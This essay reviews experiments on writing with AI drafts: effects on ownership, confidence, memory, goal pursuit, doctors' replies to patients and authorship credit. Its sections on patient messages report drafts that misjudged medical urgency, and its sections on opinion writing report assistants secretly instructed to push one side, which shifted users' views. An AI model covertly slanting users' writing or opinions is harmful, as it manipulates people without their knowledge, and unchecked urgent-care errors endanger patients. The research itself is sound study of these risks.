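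One participant read the documents, decided against the offer and wrote the essay before the chatbot became available. The participant then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept, got a list of pros and cons, and added a point about immediate financial relief to the essay. Eight people whose essays had argued only against the offer added about two arguments for it during the last 10 minutes, and all of those arguments had also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

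Here the benefit came from new content, unlike in Li and colleagues' human-primary arrangement, where the software instructed ChatGPT to polish the text without adding anything new. Ana could finish her essay on closing the streets and then ask the chatbot what a shopkeeper who disagreed with her would say. That would give her an objection to answer without changing her sentences.

### Copying at work, and the task afterwards

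Most of the experiments on AI drafts stop when the person submits the text. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak added a second task in *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning* (2026). They gave 269 professionals in fields such as human resources and communications short writing tasks like those in their jobs. One group wrote without AI, and another copied and pasted the AI's text. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a third group wrote a draft by hand and then used AI to refine it. Everyone then did another writing task without AI.

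The table compares the people who copied with the people who used no AI. The figures come from a Penn State press release, *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, which rounds most of them.

| Copying group, compared with no AI | After the first task | After the second task, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the text | nearly 20% lower | no lasting drop reported |
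| Confidence in doing the task without AI | nearly 10% lower | still lower |
| Meaning of the work | nearly 10% lower | still lower |
| Satisfaction with the result | higher | 21% lower |

Enjoyment followed the same pattern as satisfaction, and the two rose by up to 29% after the first task. People who had drafted first and then used AI didn't differ meaningfully from the no-AI group in ownership, confidence or meaning. They also avoided much of the later drop in satisfaction.

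These percentages are hard to compare with the point differences other experiments report, because a rating scale has no true zero. A drop from 5 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 20%. If the scale were numbered from 0 to 6, the same drop would be from 4 to 3, or 25%.

The copying group is an extreme form of AI-primary writing because the researchers told participants to copy. The participants gave no feedback, edited nothing and made no decisions about the text, so it would be surprising if they had felt it was theirs. Many people copy by choice, as most of Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT users reported doing, but they probably mind it less than people who are told to copy.

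The experiment also had no group that started from an AI draft and then worked hard on it. People who drafted first did more of the work than people who copied, and they did it before using the AI. Either difference could have preserved their sense of ownership. In Gero and colleagues' experiment, people felt less ownership even though they could edit the AI's draft, which suggests that permission to edit isn't enough. Most of them apparently edited very little, though, so the effect of thorough editing is unknown.

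People who drafted first clearly lost less of their sense of ownership than people who copied. The finding of no meaningful difference between drafting first and writing alone doesn't rule out a small loss, because with about 90 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

### Why the second task felt worse

Yin's explanation in the press release is that people enjoy getting a good result with little effort and are then reluctant to do the work by hand. They have also just watched an AI do part of their job well, which could make them feel replaceable.

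The order of the tasks may also explain some of the drop. The copying group did its first real writing in the second task, while everyone else had already written one text. Practice might make people more confident and more satisfied with what they write. A group that spent the first task on something unrelated to writing would have shown how much of the difference came from practice.

The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it shows that the loss of confidence and meaning lasted through one short task, but not that it would last until the next morning. Penn State's claim that people can't easily undo this loss by going back to working without AI goes further than the evidence. People who have AI for the next task too may never feel dissatisfied with unaided work, although their lower confidence in their own skill might still matter to them.

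Other evidence supports the immediate loss of meaning. *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), reports that among 408 people, doing a task with AI made it feel less meaningful and lowered their sense of ownership. The effect was weaker for people satisfied with their jobs.

Some of this loss may come from knowing that an AI was involved, regardless of what the person did. Brookings, a research institute, describes an experiment in which people judged identical advertising slogans more harshly when they were labeled as AI-made. The label also made the task seem slightly less meaningful and had a larger effect on how much effort people wanted to put in, although none of them had worked with an AI. If labels alone can do this, drafting first may help partly because it lets people think of the text as human work that an AI touched up.

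### Acting on goals that an AI worded

Some texts matter mostly for what the writer does next. In the New Year's experiment by Chi and colleagues, people who wrote their own three goals acted on an average of 1.95 of them within two weeks, compared with 1.43 for people who retyped goals the AI had written.

Ratings taken just after the goal-setting help explain the gap. People with AI goals found them less difficult than people with their own goals found theirs (4.09 versus 4.66 out of 7), and about equally clear. Yet they felt less capable of achieving them (4.98 versus 5.70), although Chi and colleagues had predicted that well-structured goals would make people at least as confident. They also gave the AI goals much lower ratings for reflecting what they truly wanted (4.92 versus 6.30).

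That last difference supports the suspicion that the AI often picked the wrong goals. If it did, an AI that improved the wording of the person's own goal might do no harm.

Chi and colleagues measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, so the later actions can't have caused it. In their model, ownership accounts for 32% of the difference in action, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero. Some of the other two thirds may arise because people who choose their own goals pick something they already do. Someone who runs every Sunday and sets a goal about running will have acted on it by the end of the week. The researchers excluded people who had set New Year's resolutions, but not people with existing habits.

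The gap in ownership narrowed by about a fifth over the two weeks, from 2.03 points to 1.61, mostly because people felt somewhat less ownership of the goals they had written themselves. Ownership of the AI's goals hardly changed. Chi and colleagues recommend that goal-setting tools start from the user's draft and suggest revisions. Their results support trying this, but the experiment didn't test it, since nobody revised anything with an AI.

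### Switching after three essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-known and longer experiment, in which 54 people, most of them students, wrote a 20-minute essay in each of three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used nothing. The researchers recorded their brain activity with electrode caps and calculated connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different places on the scalp are related. Connectivity was highest overall in people who wrote without tools and lowest in those who used ChatGPT.

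Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session. Without warning, the researchers asked people who had used ChatGPT to write alone and gave ChatGPT to those who had written alone. Each person chose from the topics they had already written about.

People who switched to writing alone had lower connectivity than the unaided group had reached in its later sessions, but higher connectivity than that group had in its first session. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret the lower connectivity as a possible after-effect of relying on ChatGPT. The first session is arguably the fairer comparison, because the people who switched were also writing their first unaided essay of the experiment. Even this comparison is doubtful, however, because they were already familiar with the topic.

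The people who wrote three essays alone before getting ChatGPT had higher brain connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in any earlier session, and they sent it more requests for information. Perhaps people who have already thought about a topic use a chatbot more actively. Kosmyna told Scientific American (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*) that the timing of AI use might be important. In the same article, the neuroscientist Adam Green points out that writing about a topic for the second time may draw on different mental resources from writing about a new one.

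Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They propose having some people return to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, because otherwise researchers can't separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic. They also calculate that the design needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, nearly three times as many as took part in the first three sessions and about nine times as many as in the fourth.

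They also doubt the brain measure. Kosmyna and colleagues counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, and a group with fewer of these doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity. Kosmyna told Scientific American that high connectivity can mean someone is deeply engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed.

The results on memory are easier to understand, but also weaker than they first appear. After the first session, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, while 16 of the 18 people who wrote alone could. By the third session, when everyone knew the question was coming, 12 of the ChatGPT users could, compared with 16 of the people who wrote alone. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from ChatGPT users paying less attention to the wording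 before they knew they would be asked to quote it. For the fourth session, Stanković and colleagues found that one part of the paper reports that the people who switched to writing alone quoted better, and another part reports the opposite.

In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to write that chatbots make people dumber or damage the brain. The fourth session is best taken as a reason to run a larger experiment on whether it matters if people write with or without the chatbot first, with everyone writing on a new topic.

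### When a first draft is worth the time

*Write the bad first draft yourself* recommends drafting before using a chatbot, but acknowledges that access to ChatGPT cut the time for Noy and Zhang's professional tasks by 40% and raised the graded quality of the work by 18%. At that rate, a 25-minute task takes 15 minutes. People who write the first draft themselves lose much of this time saving, and may also lose some of the higher marks that AI drafts tend to get.

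Starting without the chatbot is easiest to justify when the writer will need the content later. If Ana is going to speak at a council meeting about closing the streets, someone will ask about deliveries, and she will have to answer without relying on the draft. The recall scores from the water experiment suggest that she would know the material better if she had read it and started writing by herself. Starting alone is also fairly easy to justify when she has to choose something for herself, such as a goal or a position on a question she hasn't thought about, because a chatbot can only guess what she wants.

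How much time she needs is less clear. In an untimed pilot for the water experiment, people took about 20 minutes. If scores rose in a straight line between 10 and 30 minutes, people with no chatbot would overtake people with early access after about 19 minutes. So for someone working at an ordinary pace, using the chatbot first might make little difference to the essay, and starting alone would help only if they took longer than usual.

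When a deadline is close, it makes more sense to use the chatbot from the start, as long as someone checks the facts. The same goes for routine texts that nobody will discuss or reread, such as a message to arrange a meeting. People may save effort on these without losing anything they care about, and there is little evidence that a few such shortcuts harm later writing.

Writers can also divide the work in ways that fall between these extremes. Fortune (2025) reports researchers' advice that a manager writing a performance review could let AI draft the outline and then tailor it. The manager still writes the sentences, but the AI makes the first selection of what to cover. If early summaries narrowed people's reading in the water experiment, an early outline might also narrow what the manager thinks about, and the manager may forget, for example, a week when the employee covered for two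 colleagues. Writing a few notes from memory before asking for the outline would take a minute and reduce that risk.

A draft written before turning to the chatbot doesn't have to be good. *Write the bad first draft yourself* suggests spending ten minutes on a rough draft, then asking the chatbot to keep the sentences that work, explain each change and add no new points. But if those ten minutes produce only three bullet points, the chatbot will have to write nearly everything. Like Gero and colleagues' participants, the writer will then have outlined an essay that doesn't feel like their own.

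## Replies to patients and opinion essays: when the draft contains an error or a slant

A chatbot's first draft can contain a mistake or an opinion that the writer doesn't share, and the writer has to notice it to remove it. In one experiment, when doctors edited AI replies to patients, their advice was more like the AI's than like the advice they gave on their own. In several experiments on opinion writing, people who used a slanted AI assistant argued more for its side, and their own opinions then moved in the same direction. Those assistants suggested only a few words or sentences at a time, so the results are indirect evidence about complete drafts.

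### Six cancer doctors, with and without a draft

Many hospitals now use language models to draft replies to messages patients send through online portals. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) examined how this affects the advice. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, and an oncologist edited the questions to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists answered 26 questions each as they would at work. They then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they considered them acceptable to send. Nobody told them where the drafts came from.

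| | Doctors' own replies | GPT-4's drafts | Drafts after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 34 | 169 | 160 |
| Agreement between doctors (kappa) | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

Kappa measures how far two doctors agree about what to include, beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each include a backup plan in half of their replies. They would agree half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.10 would then mean that they agree in 55% of cases, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean 76%. Chen and colleagues count greater consistency as a possible benefit of the drafts, but two people who lightly edit the same draft will agree even if it is wrong.

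The drafts also changed the advice in the replies. When doctors wrote without a draft, they more often told patients to come in or said what they themselves would do next. GPT-4 more often explained the problem, suggested what patients could do at home and added a backup plan. After doctors edited the drafts, the mix of content did not differ significantly from that of the original drafts (p = 0.81), but it differed significantly from that of the replies doctors wrote on their own (p < 0.0001).

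Much of the extra material may be welcome. A doctor who writes 34 words has probably left out the explanation for lack of time, and keeping one that is already in the draft takes no extra work. A missing instruction to come in is more worrying. Suppose a patient reports new back pain and numb legs, which in someone with cancer can be an emergency. Without a draft, the doctor would have written "Go to the emergency department now." The draft instead lists common causes of back pain, with advice to rest and to call if the pain gets worse. A doctor who checks this draft for false statements could approve it.

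In 11 of 156 ratings, the doctors thought that sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm, and in one that it could cause death. In most of these cases, GPT-4 had misjudged the urgency of the problem or failed to make it clear. Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors may adopt the AI's assessment instead of using the AI to phrase their own. The experiment involved only six doctors and no real patients, so it is limited evidence for that conclusion, but the change in content was large.

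### Errors that doctors left in

The harm ratings describe the drafts before editing, so they don't show how many dangerous errors would have reached a patient. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025, in an experiment that Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, of which four contained a serious error:

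- a typing mistake in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, whose symptoms the draft attributed to a stomach bug

Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edit therefore did not prove that a doctor had checked the draft carefully. Afterwards, 18 doctors reported that they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

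All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis without a draft. A randomised trial of diagnosis provides a better comparison, although it didn't involve drafting. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

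Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Experience only partly protects against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

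### In hospitals, doctors ignore many of the drafts

Chen's and Biro's participants had to start from the draft. Doctors at work can usually ignore it, and many do. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians saw each patient's message with an AI draft and chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. They started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%). But by the researchers' measure, they kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total.

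The clinicians may have kept more of the AI's text than that last figure, a quarter, suggests. In the other 302 replies that began from a draft, they still kept a median of 58% of the draft's words. The typical draft had 50 words and the typical reply had 37, so about 29 of those 37 words should match the draft. Yet the score the researchers used to sort the replies, which is supposed to measure this kind of match, had a median of 1%. Medians don't combine exactly, but that can't explain such a large gap.

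In one published example, a doctor changed the substance of the draft. According to the draft, norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks, and it was best to send a sample after that. The doctor advised waiting four weeks, mentioned further tests if the result was high, and wished the patient a quick recovery.

The drafts didn't save significant time. Clinicians who kept a good part of a draft spent less time writing (74 seconds, compared with 88 for replies started from scratch) but more time reading first (53 seconds, compared with 34). Their replies were also longer (54 words, compared with 34).

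Use was lower in New York. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare staff used the drafts 19.4% of the time over almost a year. Rewriting the instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. In the live trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, some doctors kept the draft's pleasantries and changed the medical content, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. Doctors answering real patients may know them, and will have to deal with the consequences if the advice is wrong.

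These hospital studies measured use, editing and time, so they don't show how often an error reached a patient. Doctors probably discard the worst drafts, which makes the risk per message lower than in Biro's experiment and limits it to drafts that look good enough to keep.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much clinicians would have to edit an AI draft to turn it into the reply they would have written themselves. They compared AI drafts, sentence by sentence, with clinicians' replies to 300 real patient messages. Without special training or instructions, three small models produced drafts that covered an average of 26% of the content in the clinicians' replies. Only 7% of the drafts' content matched those replies, so a clinician who wanted to send their own reply would have had to delete the other 93%. The models were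 especially poor at asking patients for more information.

Chen's doctors deleted far less than 93%. Some of that difference must come from the models, since GPT-4 is much stronger than the small ones. Doctors also differ from one another, so a colleague's reply would need editing too. But the difference also suggests that people usually judge a draft by whether it is acceptable, not whether they would have written it themselves.

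Better models reduce the need for editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.95 for drafts from the tool built into the records software. The clinicians also expected to edit the hospital systems' drafts much less. Fewer errors should mean fewer harmful replies, but Biro and colleagues point out that people check less carefully as a system becomes more reliable. The remaining errors could therefore be the ones doctors are least likely to catch.

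### An assistant with an opinion

A slant in the draft may be harder to notice than an error, because a doctor can look up whether a drug name is right, but someone writing about a political question can't check an opinion in the same way.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned about a third to write alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, built on GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing. For half of these participants, a hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media is good, and for the other half that it is bad.

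Other people then labelled each sentence by the opinion it expressed. Participants with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and participants with the negative one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Yet participants with an assistant wrote, on average, 63% of their sentences without accepting any of its suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from it.

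### Telling a change of text from a change of mind

An assistant can change what people write without changing their opinions. If Ana's assistant suggests a sentence against closing the streets, she might accept it because it sounds good or because she wants to finish. To find out whether the assistant also changes writers' opinions, researchers have to ask for those opinions separately after the writing is done, and compare the answers with those of people randomly assigned to write without the assistant.

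Also asking Ana for her opinion before she writes would give a more precise answer, but it might make her stick to what she said. Jakesch and colleagues avoided this by asking people at the end to recall their earlier opinion. But those recollections had shifted slightly towards the assistant's side, so they were not an unbiased baseline.

In the survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions in the survey moved by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, less than half the shift of about 0.5 in the opinions people expressed in their texts.

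Hurry explains only part of the change in the texts. The assistant's effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and about half as large, but still clear, among those who took four to six minutes.

The survey result could also come from a wish to be consistent, since someone who has just argued that social media is good may answer the same way. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask the main question straight after the writing, but the whole session took about six minutes on average, so the shift might have disappeared by the next day.

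Few participants noticed the slant. Of the people who agreed with the assistant's side, 10% thought its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The influence was there from the first sentence and didn't grow over the text, which is some evidence against the assistant gradually persuading people with good arguments.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the writing process. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with a similar assistant, and analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had finished thinking. Writers then spent their time deciding whether they agreed with them instead of coming up with their own point, and often developed the assistant's idea in their own words. They felt fully in control because they could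 always edit the text.

In the logs, people who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it, even after adjustment for the text they had accepted directly. This fits the interviews, but the assistant also continued what people had already typed, so the suggestions may not have caused the choice of topic. If Ana is about to mention deliveries, the assistant may suggest text about them when she would have written about them anyway.

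### Other topics, and warnings that didn't help

Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Members of the same group have since tested more divisive topics. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write short essays with biased suggestions. The two experiments included more than 2,500 people and covered topics such as standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side.

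The researchers also tried warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. This surprised the researchers, because warnings and corrections can protect people against misinformation. One possible reason is that people can reject misinformation as false, whereas a suggested argument about the death penalty may be true, and the bias lies in which arguments the assistant leaves out.

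*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports a similar failure with AI-written paragraphs. In a follow-up experiment with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Those who saw the warning edited the AI's paragraph about as often as those who didn't, and were about as likely to prefer it to their own.

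### From suggestions to complete drafts

In the experiments on writers' attitudes, people began the text themselves and the assistant interrupted them as they wrote. In AI-primary writing, Ana would get the whole argument before writing anything. None of these experiments randomly varied who wrote the first draft and then measured what the writer believed.

A complete draft could have more influence because there is less of the writer's own text to limit what the AI argues. When Jakesch and colleagues built their assistant, the model tended to argue for the same side as the person if the person had already argued strongly for it, so they had to add a second hidden instruction just before the person's last sentence. Even with that instruction, only 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the person had started supported the intended side, compared with 86% of the suggestions that were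 complete sentences.

The study of political paragraphs offers stronger evidence that the person's own text matters. Participants rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed their reasons and then wrote a paragraph. The model wrote its version from only one of these, chosen at random. The table shows how much readers' ratings of the writers, on qualities such as confidence and friendliness, differed between the participants' paragraphs and the model's.

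| What the AI had to work from | Average change in readers' ratings (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Only the agreement rating | 10.5 |
| The list of reasons | 10.2 |
| The whole paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 6.0 |
| The whole paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

The first row is like AI-primary writing, and the last two are like human-primary writing. Giving the AI a list of reasons barely reduced the distortion, much as the writers in Gero and colleagues' study felt little ownership of essays that an AI had written from their outlines. Giving it a full paragraph cut the distortion by about half. But everyone had written their own paragraph before they saw the AI's, so the experiment varies what the AI was given, not what the person had already thought about. Someone who started from the AI's draft would have no paragraph of their own to compare it with.

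Some of these changes were good, such as clearer and more informative writing. But the AI versions also made writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on average. Most writers had said they didn't want that, although they accepted the paragraphs. Overall, readers also judged the writers less accurately from the AI versions, as measured against what the writers reported about themselves.

There are also reasons to expect a complete draft to influence opinions less than suggestions do. Ana can tell the chatbot which side she is on, and if it argues for the other side throughout, she will notice. The assistants in the attitude experiments had hidden instructions to push one view whatever the person thought, and ordinary chatbots usually don't. A complete draft seems most likely to influence someone who asks for it before deciding what they think.

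### Small shifts in many people

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would be hard to notice in one person. Suppose opinions on a question follow a bell curve with half the population on each side. If everyone moved 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction, the split would become about 58 to 42. If only one person in 20 wrote about the question with a slanted assistant, the side it favored would gain 0.4 percentage points, which means about 28,000 people changing sides in an electorate of seven million. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election.

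The calculation assumes that the shift lasts until the vote, that people vote according to it, and that the assistant is as slanted as the ones in the experiments. Each assumption probably makes the estimate too high. The calculation also ignores people on the other side who use an assistant with a different slant.

But a slanted text can influence its readers even if its writer's opinion hasn't changed. In the political paragraph study, 7,996 readers gave their opinions before and after reading paragraphs by people who wrote alone or with AI. The paragraphs written with AI moved readers 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had greatly changed the impression a paragraph gave of its writer, and not significant where it had changed that impression little. The researchers didn't assign the size of this change at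 random, so something else about those paragraphs, such as weak human versions, could explain part of the pattern.

Different models often have similar slants, so using several may not limit their influence. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates from real conversations to make almost 2.5 million requests for texts such as essays and articles. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models tested leaned towards the same side of US political opinion. The three models in the political paragraph study came from different companies, but they never changed readers' impressions significantly in opposite directions. A person who compares drafts from all three might therefore mistake their agreement for balance.

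Strong opinions offer some protection against a slanted assistant. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions and noticed the slant more often. Prior beliefs also make some influence hard to detect. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Baumler and Daumé designed an experiment in which people wrote stories with word suggestions that either matched or challenged stereotypes about gender and sexuality. They expected stories written with the matching suggestions to differ little from those written without AI, presumably because many people would have written a stereotypical story anyway. An assistant that suggests what most people already assume may keep them from thinking of anything else, but comparing the finished texts won't reveal this.

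*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* used a simpler task, in which people chose character traits for men and women after seeing short descriptions by ChatGPT. Descriptions that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotypical, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern.

Developers could also make the drafts less slanted, but writers may like them less. In another follow-up to the political paragraph study, instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce how much extremity the AI added. Generating several paragraphs and picking the one closest to the writer's predicted position reduced it by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the more faithful paragraphs also made them sound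 less confident and less clear.

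## Who counts as the author: felt ownership, public credit and copyright

Calling someone the author of an AI-drafted text can mean that the text feels like theirs, that their name is on it, that they are responsible for what it says, or that they can stop other people from copying it. Often only some of these are true. In one experiment, people signed postcards they thought should belong to the AI. In the United States, someone who only prompted a chatbot probably has no copyright in what it writes, no matter how long they spent on the prompts, but they are still responsible for the text once they sign it.

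### Signing a postcard that the AI wrote

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied both felt ownership and public credit. In July 2022 they asked 30 people to publish four postcards on a website, as if from a trip to New York. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from three options, and were given the last. They typed an author's name under each postcard and later rated who each text should belong to, on a scale from themselves to the AI.

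Participants mostly thought the three AI postcards should belong to the AI. But for each postcard, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, and most of the others gave just their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

People felt more in control when they edited the text than when they just received it, but editing didn't significantly change whom they thought the text should belong to. Editing did affect how they shared the credit. Everyone who named the AI on the postcard they had edited also named a human, while six of the seven who named the AI on the postcard they had received named nobody else.

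In a second experiment, in December 2022, 96 people each published two postcards. Draxler and colleagues told them that an AI had written one and a ghostwriter called Sasha the other, though GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants chose the authors from a list that included the AI and Sasha, and 71 of the 96 credited the AI. In the first experiment, seven of 30 had done so for the same kind of postcard.

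The list probably explains much of the difference. An empty author box prompts people to type their own name, and anyone who wants to credit the AI has to decide what to call it. ChatGPT had also just come out, so more people may have thought AI text was worth mentioning. People's willingness to sign an AI's text without crediting it seems to depend heavily on how a website asks who wrote it.

Slightly more people, 79 of the 96, credited the human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues report very strong statistical evidence for this difference, but their test result doesn't match the counts. The test depends only on people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. With totals of 71 and 79, its statistic can be at most 8² / 8 = 8, but they report 31.92. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that people credit a human more readily than an AI, though they may well do so.

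Some participants wanted to credit Sasha to avoid hurting a person's feelings, or because the text was Sasha's intellectual property. Others compared the AI to Word, which nobody credits. Ana may take something from a human ghostwriter by leaving their name off, but only her readers could lose anything if she leaves off the chatbot's. Several participants argued for disclosure because they thought readers should know.

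People who felt less ownership were only slightly more likely to credit the AI (a correlation of 0.24). The link may be weak partly because participants were asked to whom the text *should* belong, which is closer to a question about rights than about feelings. The postcards also described an imaginary trip and were addressed to no one in particular. Someone writing to a real friend might be even less willing to add the AI's name.

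### What makes a text feel like one's own

Psychological ownership, a concept from research on organisations, is the feeling people can have that an object, an idea or a profile page is theirs, whether or not they legally own it. The feeling tends to grow when they control the thing, spend time and energy on it, or put something of themselves into it. A chatbot's draft can reduce all three at once, which makes it hard to tell which matters most.

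In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) varied how much people had to write themselves. Each of 31 people produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, each based on three given nouns, such as a boy, a boat and a cat. They wrote one story alone and got the other three from GPT-3.5 Turbo, using prompts of different lengths. They could submit each prompt only once and couldn't edit the result. The ownership score is the average of four answers about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection.

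| What the person wrote | Ownership (1–7) | Minutes spent | Similarity between prompt and story (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of about 3 words | 1.80 | 5.3 | 0.27 |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 3.9 | 0.43 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 8.4 | 0.59 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 9.5 | – |

Lengthening the prompt from three words to an average of 67 raised felt ownership by 2.1 points, while the next 93 words added 0.67. In a second experiment, 34 other people had to write prompts of at least 150, 175 or 200 words. Their ownership scores were almost the same at all three minimums (4.69, 4.70 and 4.54), compared with 6.19 when they wrote the story alone. Joshi and Vogel conclude that ownership levels off once the prompt is about as long as the story.

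A 150-word prompt for a 150-word story is practically a first draft, which the chatbot then rewrites completely. Of the 62 longer prompts in the first experiment, 58 contained some of the plot, and 25 of those contained only plot and read like unfinished stories. Compared with writing the story themselves, people who wrote prompts of this length saved about a minute and felt 1.7 points less ownership. So writing first isn't enough to make a text feel like one's own if the AI then replaces all the sentences.

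In a follow-up study, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) made short prompts tedious to submit. The 29 participants had to hold down a button for up to a minute, or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, to send a prompt. Longer prompts required less holding or sliding.

| | Ordinary button | Holding the button | Moving the slider |
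|---|---|---|---|
| Median prompt length in words | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Median ownership (0–100) | 28 | 41 | 48 |

Another 30 people used the same three designs and also saw AI suggestions for details to add. With the suggestions, the median prompts for the two tedious designs grew to at least 150 words, but people did not feel significantly more ownership. Across both experiments, ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding people found the task than to how much they wrote. This fits the idea that thinking about the story matters more than typing it. However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice could explain some of the rise.

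One participant said that moving the slider felt like work, and that having to work for the story made them feel slightly more connected to it. But moving a slider contributes nothing to a story. If such effort can make a text feel more like one's own, that feeling is a poor guide to who contributed what and should not decide who gets credit.

### Personalised help with opposite effects

Adapting AI text to the writer, which might make it feel less foreign, had opposite effects on ownership in two experiments from 2026. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the AI offered one sentence at a time, and people who had supplied a sample of their own writing felt more ownership. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues found that people felt less ownership when the AI based its suggestions on passages they had highlighted.

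Qin and colleagues asked 46 people to read two newspaper articles on opposite sides of an issue, such as vaping or assisted suicide, and then write an essay of 350 to 500 words. Everyone could highlight passages while reading and ask GPT-4.1 for suggestions while writing. For about half of the participants, chosen at random, the AI used only the passages they had highlighted, while for the rest it used both articles in full. Participants knew which material the AI was using.

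| | Zhang and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI adapted to | the writer's own prose | the writer's highlights in two articles |
| AI's share of the text | about 30%, and 5 points higher with personalisation | 71% without personalisation, 92% with it |
| Effect of personalisation on ownership (1–7) | +0.43 | −1.08 |

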